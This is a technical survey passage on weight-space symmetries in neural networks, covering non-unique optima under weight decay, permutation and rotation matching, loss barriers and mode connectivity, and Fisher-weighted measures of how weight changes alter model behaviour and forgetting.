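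With a penalty on ‖ABᵀ‖², one can multiply each column of A by any nonzero number and divide the corresponding column of B by the same number. This changes the cosine similarities without changing the predictions or the penalty. Suppose two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Shrinking the second coordinate tenfold gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a similarity of 0.98. Shrinking the first coordinate instead gives a similarity of −0.98. Steck and colleagues found that if the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of 0.

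The alternative penalty ‖XA‖² + ‖B‖² fixes the scale of each dimension, so the optimal solutions differ only by a rotation. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the angle between any two of them, so the similarities within one model become unique, though not necessarily a good measure of how alike the items are. The raw embeddings of two separately trained models still aren't comparable, since each model may have its own rotation.

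### Weight decay as a lasso

In the cases so far, nearly all the optima of a given problem compute the same function. This does not hold for ReLU networks, and the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, helps explain why.

In the earlier linear model, two features are equal in every training example, so only their total weight affects the fit to the training data. If the best total is 4, the lasso penalty is 4 for the weights (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), and for every other division into non-negative parts. All of these solutions are therefore optimal under the lasso, whereas the ridge penalty is smallest at (2, 2). The solutions (4, 0) and (0, 4) are 5.66 apart and compute different functions.

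Tibshirani (2013), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, worked out when the lasso has more than one solution. It has either one or infinitely many, because any average of two solutions is also a solution. All of them give the same predictions on the training data and have the same total penalty. The solution is unique if the features are in "general position", a condition that excludes coincidences such as three features lying on one line. Features drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, even if there are more features than examples, but duplicated or categorical features may not.

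Weight decay on a ReLU network is a lasso in disguise. For a unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight w,

(‖u‖² + w²)/2 ≥ |w|·‖u‖

with equality when the two have the same length. Rescaling can always achieve equality, so at an optimum the penalty on each unit is proportional to the size of its contribution. The network therefore behaves like a linear model with a lasso penalty in which every possible hidden unit is a feature. There are infinitely many such features, and Tibshirani's probability-one result doesn't cover them, because they are all functions of the same few inputs.

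### Equally good networks that compute different functions

Ergen and Pilanci (2020), in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, give an example with five data points, whose inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and whose targets are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the penalty covers the weights but not the biases. Among all networks that fit the data exactly, they look for a network with the smallest penalty.

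One solution joins the points with straight lines, so it is flat at 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. Another keeps rising after x = 0, peaks at 2 when x = 0.5, and comes down through the point at x = 1.

Both solutions have the smallest possible penalty. If each unit has an incoming weight of 1 or −1, its outgoing weight is the change in slope at its fold. The sum of the absolute outgoing weights is therefore at least the total change in slope. Any function through the five points must have a slope of −2 or less somewhere, then 2 or more, then −2 or less again, so the sum is at least 8. It is exactly 8 for both solutions. One changes slope from 2 to −2 in two steps, at 0 and 1, and the other in a single step at 0.5. Infinitely many functions between them have the same penalty.

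The tie doesn't depend on these exact numbers. If the targets change slightly, the slopes between neighbouring points still go up once and then down in two stages, and the second stage can still happen early, late or all at once. Ergen and Pilanci also found that the tie persists when the network only has to minimise squared error plus a positive penalty, and list four different functions with the same penalised loss. Their general theory covers any network with at least a critical number of hidden units, which is at most the number of training examples plus one.

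Penalising the biases makes ties harder to construct but doesn't exclude them. In Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, an example has only two data points, with inputs −√3 and √3 and a target of 1 for both. The loss is half the sum of squared errors plus 0.05 times the sum of all squared parameters. One optimum uses a single unit to compute the constant 0.95. Another uses two units:

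0.475·ReLU(½ + (√3/2)x) + 0.475·ReLU(½ − (√3/2)x)

This function is also 0.95 at both data points and has the same penalty. But it is 0.475 at x = 0 and 4.35 at x = 10.

Weight-space distance doesn't distinguish this difference from a reordering of the hidden units. Suppose a network with three hidden units has the constant function's unit in the first position and the other two positions blank. Moving that unit to the second position gives the same function at a distance of 1.95. A network with the first position blank and the two-unit function in the other two is also 1.95 away from the original.

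### The full set of optima

*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) describes all the optima of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, trained with a positive weight-decay penalty and a strictly convex loss such as squared error. As before, the width must reach a critical value that is at most the number of examples plus one.

A ReLU unit divides the training examples into those on which it is active and those on which it outputs zero. Only finitely many divisions are possible, and for each one the unit acts as a linear function of the active examples. Training can therefore be rewritten as a convex problem, a version of the lasso that selects whole units instead of single weights. The optima of this convex problem form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube. Converting them back into network weights turns the polytope into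 a curved surface.

All the optima give the same outputs on the training data and have the same Euclidean norm. The sign of a unit's outgoing weight and the way the unit divides the examples determine the direction of its incoming weights, so only the sizes of the units can vary. The optimum is unique, apart from reordering and splitting, exactly when the usable units' outputs on the training data are linearly independent. In the two-point example, there are three usable units, with outputs proportional to (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The last two add up to twice the first, so the first unit, rescaled, can replace the other two without changing the fit.

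Because the norms are equal, choosing the optimum with the smallest norm doesn't break the tie. Mishkin and Pilanci suggest also minimising the sum of the fourth powers of the units' incoming and outgoing norms, which selects a single network up to reordering. In the two-point example, this rule selects a blend of the two functions above, one third of the constant and two thirds of the other, but a different rule would select a different function.

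They also tested how much the choice matters on ten small classification datasets. For each, they trained a network and then searched its set of optima in four ways. The table shows the median test accuracy for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Fourth-power rule | A corner of the polytope | Lowest error on validation data | Lowest error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse-colic | 75% | 59% | 74% | 85% |
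| mammographic | 77% | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| parkinsons | 74% | 74% | 65% | 88% |
| pima | 68% | 68% | 68% | 87% |
| fertility | 66% | 69% | 65% | 64% |

Across all ten datasets, the best and worst choices differed by 5 to 26 percentage points. The networks in the last column were chosen using the test answers, so nobody could achieve those results in practice. Without that column, the gaps range from 0 to 20 points, and 20 points is still a large gap for networks with the same training outputs and the same norm.

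For the same kind of network and penalty, Kim and colleagues proved that whether one can move between optima without leaving the set depends on the width. At the smallest width that allows the convex form, there are finitely many optima, all isolated. One more unit allows splitting, which joins some of them into continuous curves. Once there are more units than examples, the whole set is connected. They also proved that, for networks with c outputs and a width of at least c times the number of examples plus one, there is a path from any starting point to any chosen optimum along which the penalised loss never rises.

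The two-point example goes through all these stages as the number of hidden units grows from one to three. With one hidden unit, the constant function is the only optimum, and weight decay leaves a single setting of the weights. With two units, the split versions of the constant form a curve, and the other function is isolated from it. With three, one can change either function gradually into the other without raising the loss. A path of constant loss between two networks is therefore not evidence that they compute the same function.

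### How common are such ties?

Boursier and Flammarion proved in 2023 that the smallest-norm network that fits the data computes a unique function if the input is one-dimensional, the penalty covers the biases, and the network has a skip connection (here, an extra linear term that is not penalised). Kim and colleagues constructed infinitely many datasets that have infinitely many optimal functions when there is no skip connection. For one such dataset of five points, gradient descent on a network with ten hidden units reached different optimal functions from different initialisations. They also showed that uniqueness can fail with two-dimensional inputs, even if the network has a skip connection.

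Their constructions place the data points very precisely, though, and they conjecture that such datasets have measure zero when all of a network's parameters are penalised. The accuracy gaps that Mishkin and Pilanci found on real data seem to contradict this. The gaps may arise because several of these datasets contain categorical or rounded values, which produce coincidences that would not occur in a random dataset. The conjecture also wouldn't cover Ergen and Pilanci's five-point example, where the biases are not penalised and ties remain after small changes in the data. Many practitioners also exempt biases from weight decay.

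Weakening the penalty doesn't select a single optimum either. For networks with one hidden layer, Martinet and Bungert (2026) proved in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* that as weight decay tends to zero, the regularised optima approach optimal networks of the smallest norm. Their theorem concerns losses that control a function's slopes as well as its values over a whole region, and it allows different sequences of optima to approach different networks.

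### Posteriors over weights

Bayesian methods assign a probability to every setting of the weights rather than choosing one. This distribution, called the posterior, combines how well each setting fits the data with a prior belief about the weights. The most common prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, which has the same effect as weight decay. Settings with equal penalised loss then have equal posterior density, so every ambiguity that weight decay leaves appears as an extra peak or ridge in the posterior.

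In the toy network, the posterior has two equal peaks, at (√3, √3) and (−√3, −√3). The mean of the weights is (0, 0), which computes the zero function, although both peaks give the function 3x. The spread of the weights therefore exaggerates the uncertainty about the function. Averaging the predictions instead of the weights avoids this problem.

In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024) trained a classifier with two hidden units 10,000 times and plotted the two output weights against each other. The plot was symmetric, with the main peak appearing twice. Removing the differences in scale made the peaks tighter, and putting the units in a standard order removed the duplicate. A sample of a few larger networks may likewise look diverse only because several of them compute the same function with different weights.

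They also checked whether weight decay removes unequal scaling in practice. They proved that each network has exactly one rescaling with the smallest penalty, but none of the many small image classifiers they trained with weight decay reached it, and all had larger weights than necessary. Their explanation is that the pull towards the balanced scaling is weaker than the noise from training on random batches.

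Even without noise, weight decay balances a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights slowly. Under gradient descent in very small steps, the difference between their squared lengths shrinks by a factor of e^(−2λt), where λ is the weight decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. After 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 with a weight decay of 0.0001, 45% of the initial difference remains.

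The optimiser also affects the final weights. Eshima and Yamada trained networks with a penalty so strong that, for large widths, the only optimum has all weights equal to zero. Stochastic gradient descent drove the weights to zero, but Adam and its variant AdamW did not. A trained network's weights therefore often depend on its starting point, optimiser and training length in ways that the regularised optimum would not.

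## Matching two networks before measuring their distance

Weight decay doesn't remove permutations and rotations, so a fair comparison of two separately trained networks has to undo them. The usual approach is to search the equivalent copies of one network for the copy closest to the other:

d(A, B) = min over g of ‖θ_A − g·θ_B‖

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' parameters, and g ranges over the symmetries. This minimum is called the distance modulo symmetry, and searching for the g that achieves it is called matching.

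For example, suppose one network has incoming weights (1, 3) and outgoing weights (2, −1), and another has incoming weights (2.9, 1.1) and outgoing weights (−1, 2.1). With the units in this order, the networks are 5.08 apart. Swapping the second network's units reduces the distance to 0.17.

Applying the same reordering, sign flip or rotation to both networks leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the minimum distance over these symmetries is the same whichever equivalent copies one starts from. Rescaling doesn't preserve distances, as in the example f(x) = abx, so one has to fix the scale before looking for a minimum.

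### Matching by weights and by activations

In a network with one hidden layer, finding the best order is an assignment problem, in which each unit in one network is paired with a different unit in the other to bring the networks as close as possible. Reordering doesn't change a network's norm, so the closest copy is the one with the largest total dot product between paired units. Pairing the most similar units first can miss the best order. Suppose unit A1 has a dot product of 10 with B1 and 9 with B2, while A2 has 9 with B1 and 1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 11, but the other pairing gives 18. Standard algorithms find the best assignment exactly, in time roughly proportional to n³ for n hidden units.

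Deeper networks are much harder to match because reordering one layer's units also rearranges the next layer's weight matrix, so the best order for each layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) proved in *Git Re-Basin* that with two or more hidden layers the problem is NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best.

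The algorithm matches one layer at a time. It holds the order of units in every other layer fixed, solves the assignment problem for the chosen layer, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and always terminates, but it can stop at an order that isn't the best, so the resulting distance is only an upper bound on the distance modulo permutation.

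Activation matching records each unit's activations on a set of examples, then pairs units across the two networks to minimise the total squared difference between their activations. A unit's activation doesn't depend on the order of the units below it, so each layer is a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly. But because the solution minimises the difference between activations, it may not minimise the distance between the weights. A third method in *Git Re-Basin* trains the permutation to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results but needed by far the most computation.

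### Fixing the scale first

Matching can pair the wrong units if their scales differ. For example, the networks ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂) and 10ReLU(0.1x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂) compute the same function, but their weights are 9.04 apart in the order shown. Swapping the second network's units reduces this distance to 8.25, so weight matching selects the swap, although it pairs each unit with one that takes a different input. If we first rescale every unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, the two networks have identical weights.

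In 2022, Pittorino and co-authors proposed normalising the weights and then aligning the units. Normalising puts the scale of the weights in a canonical form, and matching units between each pair of networks avoids the sudden jumps that sorting can cause. But the order of a network's units then depends on which network it is compared with, so comparing 1,000 models with one another takes 499,500 matchings. Straight lines between normalised networks also leave the set of normalised networks. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has length 0.71 instead of 1. Paths that stay within the set have to be curved.

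### Loss barriers and the single-basin conjecture

Much of the research on matching aims to average networks, so it measures success by the loss barrier instead of the distance. With L for the loss, the barrier is

max over λ from 0 to 1 of L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)

Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. Some researchers instead subtract the average of the losses at the two ends, which matters if the two networks perform differently. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the line, the barrier is 0 by the formula above and 0.5 by the alternative.

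Frankle and co-authors introduced this test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies with different random data orders and image augmentations, and measured the barrier between the resulting networks. According to Crisostomi's summary, standard image models become stable early in training, and copies made after that point end in the same linearly connected region.

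In 2021, Entezari and co-authors conjectured that if networks are wide enough, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds from different initialisations have no loss barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three of their matching methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they were the first to remove the barrier between separately trained ResNets (networks with residual connections), but only for very wide ones. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, put the required width at 32 times the usual for ResNet-20 and four times for VGG-16, an image network without residual connections. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, matching lowered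 the barrier by 67% but didn't remove it.

Ainsworth and colleagues also found that connectivity emerges during training, and they constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation can connect. Ordinary training doesn't seem to find such solutions, so the example doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that connectivity depends on how networks are trained as well as on their architecture.

A high barrier can remain even when the units are well matched, because averaging reduces the variance of their activations. If two matched units have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the average of their activations has (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance. With ρ = 0.4, the variance falls by 30%, and this reduction can build up from layer to layer. Jordan and co-authors (2022) rescaled and shifted each averaged unit's activations to restore their usual mean and spread. This extended the zero-barrier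 results to networks with batch normalisation, according to Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. But the corrected network is no longer the plain average of the two sets of weights, so its barrier is measured along a slightly different path.

The conjecture also leaves open whether one order per network is enough for a whole collection. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that most of the evidence concerns pairs. Even if one order connects B to A and another connects C to A, the reordered B and C may not connect to each other. The paper found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases, the first sign that a single order for each might work.

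### How much of the distance comes from symmetry

Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching removes the barrier between two networks without bringing their weights much closer together. The table shows their averages over five pairs of networks. The last column is the barrier predicted from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two ends, a method that works if the networks are close.

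| Network and data | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction | Barrier after matching | Predicted barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 800 | 746 | 7% | 0.04 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 711 | 661 | 7% | 0.17 | 7.52 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 122 | 100 | 18% | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81 | 65 | 20% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

If the two networks have equal norms and start with a cosine similarity of zero, a 7% reduction in distance raises the similarity to about 0.13, and a 20% reduction raises it to about 0.36. Matched networks remain far apart in both distance and cosine similarity.

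Some of the reduction may even be due to chance, because matching slightly shortens the distance between even unrelated networks. Two networks with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, whose weights are all independent random numbers of equal variance, have a cosine similarity of about 0. Choosing the best of the 512! orders of one network's hidden units raises the similarity to about 0.1, which shortens the distance by about 5%. A small reduction is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated networks of the same shape.

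Ito and colleagues explain the vanishing barrier using each weight matrix's singular values, or stretching factors. Separately trained networks had nearly the same singular values, and reordering units can't change them. Matching mainly lined up the directions with the largest singular values, which most influence a layer's output.

Aligning the strongest direction of two matrices can have little effect on the distance between them. Suppose each matrix has one singular value of 10 and 300 singular values of 1. If all their directions are unrelated, the matrices are 28.3 apart. Perfectly aligning the strongest direction, which is ten times as strong as any other, reduces the distance by only 13%, to 24.5.

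Matching might have missed a much better order of units. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, avoided this problem by building networks whose units aren't interchangeable. In their more successful design, some of each unit's incoming weights stay fixed at random values during training, and the positions of these weights differ from unit to unit. Any two networks they compared had the same fixed weights. The table gives the barrier at the midpoint between separately trained networks.

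| Network and data | Ordinary networks | Ordinary networks after matching | Networks with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, ogbn-arXiv | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Removing the symmetries lowered the barriers at least as much as matching did, but the trained networks were often still about as far apart as ordinary ones. Together with Ito and colleagues' measurements, this is good evidence that permutations do not account for most of the distance between separately trained networks, at least in image models of this kind.

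Much of the remaining distance may come from weights that have little effect on the network's outputs for the data. On each example, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a multiple of the layer's input. If those inputs stay within 50 of 512 dimensions throughout training, plain gradient descent without weight decay never changes the weights in the other 462. Two runs with independent random starts then keep about 90% of their initial squared distance in that layer's incoming weights, whatever they learn. No reordering of the units can remove this part of the distance, because it comes from the initialisation.

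*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) uses the same low-dimensional structure to explain why some attempts to remove symmetries fail. If a unit can't use one pixel, it may recover the same information from neighbouring pixels, so two units can still exchange roles on real data even though the architecture distinguishes them. The importance of such an exchange depends on how much larger the weights must become, since training tends to favour small weights.

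Large fixed weights can make such exchanges difficult if the weights differ between units in directions in which the inputs vary. For m units and inputs that vary in k dimensions, the guaranteed gap between the two most similar units shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/k) as m grows. With 512 units, this factor is 0.78 for k = 50 but about 0.000004 for k = 1. Fixing only the biases makes the units differ in a single dimension, which probably explains why Lim and colleagues found it ineffective. However, Bürgin and colleagues proved that if the fixed weights dominate the trainable ones, a two-layer ReLU network cannot approximate certain functions well.

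### When copies of one network separate

Researchers can also test the role of permutations with copies of a single network, since the copies' units start in the same order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it and added a small perturbation to one copy. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness identical, so any divergence came from the perturbation.

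For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, perturbing the weights at the start of training by only 0.01% of their initial size led to a large barrier at the end, and changing a single weight was enough. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the initial scale, produced any barrier.

Matching didn't reduce these barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, not the same function with its neurons in a different order. They can't rule out that a better algorithm would find a suitable order. But weight matching does lower the barrier between ordinary ResNets with different initialisations, as in Lim and colleagues' experiments, so its complete failure here favours Kwok and colleagues' explanation. Two networks can therefore share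 an initialisation, and even the order of their training data, without remaining linearly connected.

They also compared the barriers with distances and internal activations. Among ResNet-20s, the barrier rose steadily with the logarithm of the Euclidean distance between the copies. Among BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the two had little or no correlation. How well distance predicts connectivity therefore depends on the setting. Networks with higher barriers also had less similar activations, but the activations still differed when the barrier was zero.

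A shared pretrained base doesn't guarantee connectivity either. BERT copies fine-tuned on the same question-answering task had higher barriers between them when they started from a checkpoint at 2 million pretraining steps than when they started from one at 20,000 or 200,000.

### Rotations and transformers

Matching transformers requires rotations as well as permutations. Finding the best rotation is easier than finding the best order. If R_A and R_B collect the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖R_A − R_B Q‖ can be computed exactly with one singular value decomposition. But the best rotation depends on the order of heads and hidden units, and the best order depends on the rotation, so finding both together remains hard.

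Theus and colleagues match attention heads by comparing the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which don't depend on the invertible matrices that can be inserted inside a head. They then refine the match by training. At each step, their algorithm mixes one model with the transformed copy of the other, measures the mixture's loss on real data, and adjusts the permutations and the rotation to lower that loss. These adjustments don't change the function either model computes.

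*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extends this approach to much larger models. Li and Shen also train the matrices inside each head, and they transform both models instead of one. Transforming both adds no freedom, because the two transformations could be combined into one, but it makes the search easier. The table shows the barriers from both studies, with Li and Shen's results in the last three rows.

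| Models and data | No matching | Weight matching | Trained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2-style models, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large image transformers, ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M language models, WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B language models, WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

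Rotations clearly matter, because when Theus and colleagues allowed only permutations in the residual stream, the barrier on CIFAR-10 after training the alignment was 0.45 instead of zero. Weight matching works much less well in the larger models, and for Pythia-1B it slightly raised the barrier. Training barely changed the permutations that weight matching had found. In the small models, it mostly adjusted the rotation, by less than 45 degrees in most directions.

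The barrier of 0.18, which Li and Shen describe as near zero, corresponds to a rise of about 20% in perplexity, a measure of a language model's uncertainty that grows exponentially with the loss. Barriers stayed low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but were significantly higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model, so size alone doesn't determine whether alignment succeeds.

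*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) also rotates attention layers, a step that can precede existing methods of averaging models. However, trained alignment has a drawback for measuring distance, because it searches for equivalent copies with a low loss between them, and these need not be the closest pair. A Euclidean distance measured after such training is therefore not the distance modulo symmetry.

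### What a zero barrier proves

If the barrier is zero, the networks along the line perform about as well as the two at its ends, on the data and loss used to measure the barrier. That is enough for averaging the two models, but it doesn't prove that those two models compute the same function.

Softmax regression, for example, has a convex loss, so there is never a barrier between any two settings of its weights, however different their predictions. The same is true of a linear model trained with squared error. In the earlier example with two identical features, there is no barrier between the weights (4, 0) and (0, 4), although they compute different functions.

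Ainsworth and colleagues found a less artificial case. They split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into two unbalanced parts. They trained one ResNet on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and a second on the remainder. After matching, a weighted average of the two networks had a lower test loss on all the classes than either network, though not a higher accuracy.

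A zero barrier also does not prove that the units correspond. In 2025 experiments, Ito and colleagues averaged very wide image classifiers without matching them. The average was nearly as accurate as the originals, and it stayed accurate even when they first shuffled one network's units at random. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the barrier was 0.09 without matching and 0.17 with it.

This works because each wide network uses only a small part of its layers' capacity. Averaging the first layers produces roughly the sum of half of each network's activations. In the next layer, each network's weights respond to its own activations and hardly at all to the other's, so the two networks operate side by side within one set of weights. The final logits are roughly a scaled-down version of the average of the two networks' logits. In a four-layer network they shrink by a factor of eight,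 so logits of (8, 0) would become (1, 0) and the first class's probability would fall from 0.9997 to 0.73. The predicted class stays the same, but the loss rises. The barrier approached zero only after Ito and colleagues multiplied the logits by a suitable constant. The effect also depended on weight decay, which limits the number of directions each layer uses.

A high barrier is also ambiguous, since a network and its own shuffled copy can have a high barrier between them even though they compute the same function. If the barrier remains after matching, the networks may have learned different functions, or the algorithm may have failed to find a better alignment.

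If the barrier between two networks is near zero without any matching, that is some evidence that they share a lineage. Independently trained networks of ordinary width usually have high barriers between them, while copies of one network that separate late in training have almost none. This inference fails for very wide networks. A high barrier also doesn't show that two networks are unrelated, since changing one weight at the start of training can be enough to put a barrier between two copies of the same network.

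## Same distance, different effect: weight change against change in behaviour

Two weight changes of equal size can have very different effects even in a model without symmetries. Consider the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs are independent with mean zero, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 0.0001. Different weights always give different functions here, so the model has no symmetries. Raising w₁ by 0.1 produces a mean squared change in the output of 0.01, while raising w₂ by 0.1 produces one of 0.000001, which is 10,000 times smaller.

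Correlation between inputs also affects how much a weight change alters the output. If both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, raising both weights by 0.1 produces a mean squared change in output of 0.0398. Raising one weight and lowering the other by 0.1 produces a mean squared change of 0.0002, because the two effects nearly cancel.

If the weights of a linear model change by δ, the mean squared change in its output is δᵀHδ, where H is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. Squared Euclidean distance is just δᵀδ, which leaves out H. *OptRot* (2025), a paper on storing language models' weights with fewer bits, uses a similar formula to estimate how much rounding will change a model's outputs. It weights each layer's rounding errors by a matrix H and adds up the results.

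### From weight changes to KL divergence

A similar formula holds for small changes to any network that outputs probabilities. Suppose that a model gives class k the probability pₖ on some input, and that changing the weights adds uₖ to that class's logit. The new probabilities are proportional to pₖe^(uₖ), and the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is exactly

KL = log(Σₖ pₖe^(uₖ)) − Σₖ pₖuₖ

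If the u's are small, the first-order terms cancel and leave

KL ≈ ½(Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)²)

This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. Adding the same constant to every logit gives a variance of zero, as the softmax's shift invariance requires.

For a small weight change δ, the logit changes are approximately Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Averaging over inputs gives a local rule:

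KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ, where F is the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. F is the Fisher information matrix, and √(δᵀFδ) is a Fisher-weighted distance. The error in the rule shrinks with the cube of the size of δ (*Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, 2026). A very short step along an orbit leaves the logits unchanged, so its Fisher-weighted length is almost zero.

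For a model with a billion parameters, F has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes all of it. In *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025) keep only the diagonal and replace each entry with the average for its weight matrix. To approximate the KL divergence, they multiply each matrix's average Fisher information by the squared Euclidean distance the matrix has moved, add up the results and halve the total. The averages vary substantially between matrices, so plain Euclidean distance is not enough. They also use the averages to decide how precisely to store each matrix. A matrix with four times the average Fisher information of another gets one more bit per weight, which halves its rounding errors. Allocating bits this way saved up to 0.25 bits per parameter in large language models.

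### Where the local rule breaks down

The rule can underestimate or overestimate the KL divergence when the logits change a lot. If one of two classes has a probability of 0.01, raising its logit by 5 lifts its probability to 0.60. The rule gives a KL divergence of 0.12, but the true value is 0.86. If both classes start at 0.5 and one logit rises by 10, the rule gives 12.5 and the true value is 4.3. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which applies the same approximation to small edits of a model's activations, notes that neither quantity is an upper bound on the other.

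The rule can also fail because the logits don't change in proportion to the weights. In the toy network f(x) = abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 4) and (4, 1) compute the same function, so the KL divergence between them is 0. If the output has normally distributed noise of variance 1 and the inputs have an average square of 1, the rule at (1, 4) predicts a divergence of 40.5. Matching is therefore still necessary, because Fisher weighting discounts movement along an orbit only when the step is short.

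A poor estimate of F can make the rule fail even where it should hold. In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta, to 4 bits, which raised its loss by 0.100. From the slope of the loss, they predicted a rise of 0.0009, and their Fisher-based estimate of the curvature changed that prediction by only −0.00006. They conclude that the rounded weights are too far from the originals for a local approximation to work.

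Their own measurements suggest a different cause. Moving only a tenth of the way to the rounded weights raised the loss by 0.0010. Moving the whole way raised it almost exactly 100 times as much, as expected for a quadratic function. The loss was therefore close to quadratic all the way, and the estimated curvature was about 1,600 times too small. One possible reason is averaging the gradients before squaring them. With 1,000 tokens, most of the gradients cancel in the average, and the estimate can be up to 1,000 times too small.

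### Which measure predicts forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares measures of change to find which best predicts this damage. The comparison is one of the most direct tests of weight distance as a guide to behaviour.

They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get the parity right, so any even digit was a correct answer for an image of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Because each digit image has several correct answers, networks can do equally well on the digits while giving quite different outputs.

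The fine-tuning methods fell into two groups. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learned from fixed labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In reinforcement learning, the network produced its own answers, and training made the correct ones more likely. Varying the learning rate, schedule and stopping point gave about 500 networks for each method. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each measure of change, then computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

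| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL divergence, forward | 0.96 |
| Outputs | KL divergence, reverse | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs | Euclidean (L2) distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes (L1) | 0.34 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights | Spectral norm (largest singular value of the change) | 0.58 |
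| Activations | L1 | 0.52 |
| Activations | L2 | 0.55 |

Forward KL averages over the original network's probabilities, while reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned network's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. All four output measures used images of digits, although the forgetting was on images of clothing.

Some networks forgot nothing after large weight changes, and others forgot after small ones. Fisher weighting did not make weight change a reliable predictor of forgetting, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed F on inputs from the old task, where the forgetting happened. Perhaps the changes were too large for the local rule, or the estimate of F was too crude. Comparing outputs did not always help either, since the L2 distance between probabilities predicted forgetting no better than the best weight measures did.

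Shenfeld and colleagues also tested forward KL by intervening on it. They worked out which labels of the correct parity would keep the network closest to its original predictions, and trained on those. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although it had caused more with the other labels. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, and it supports their explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it reweights answers the model already gives.

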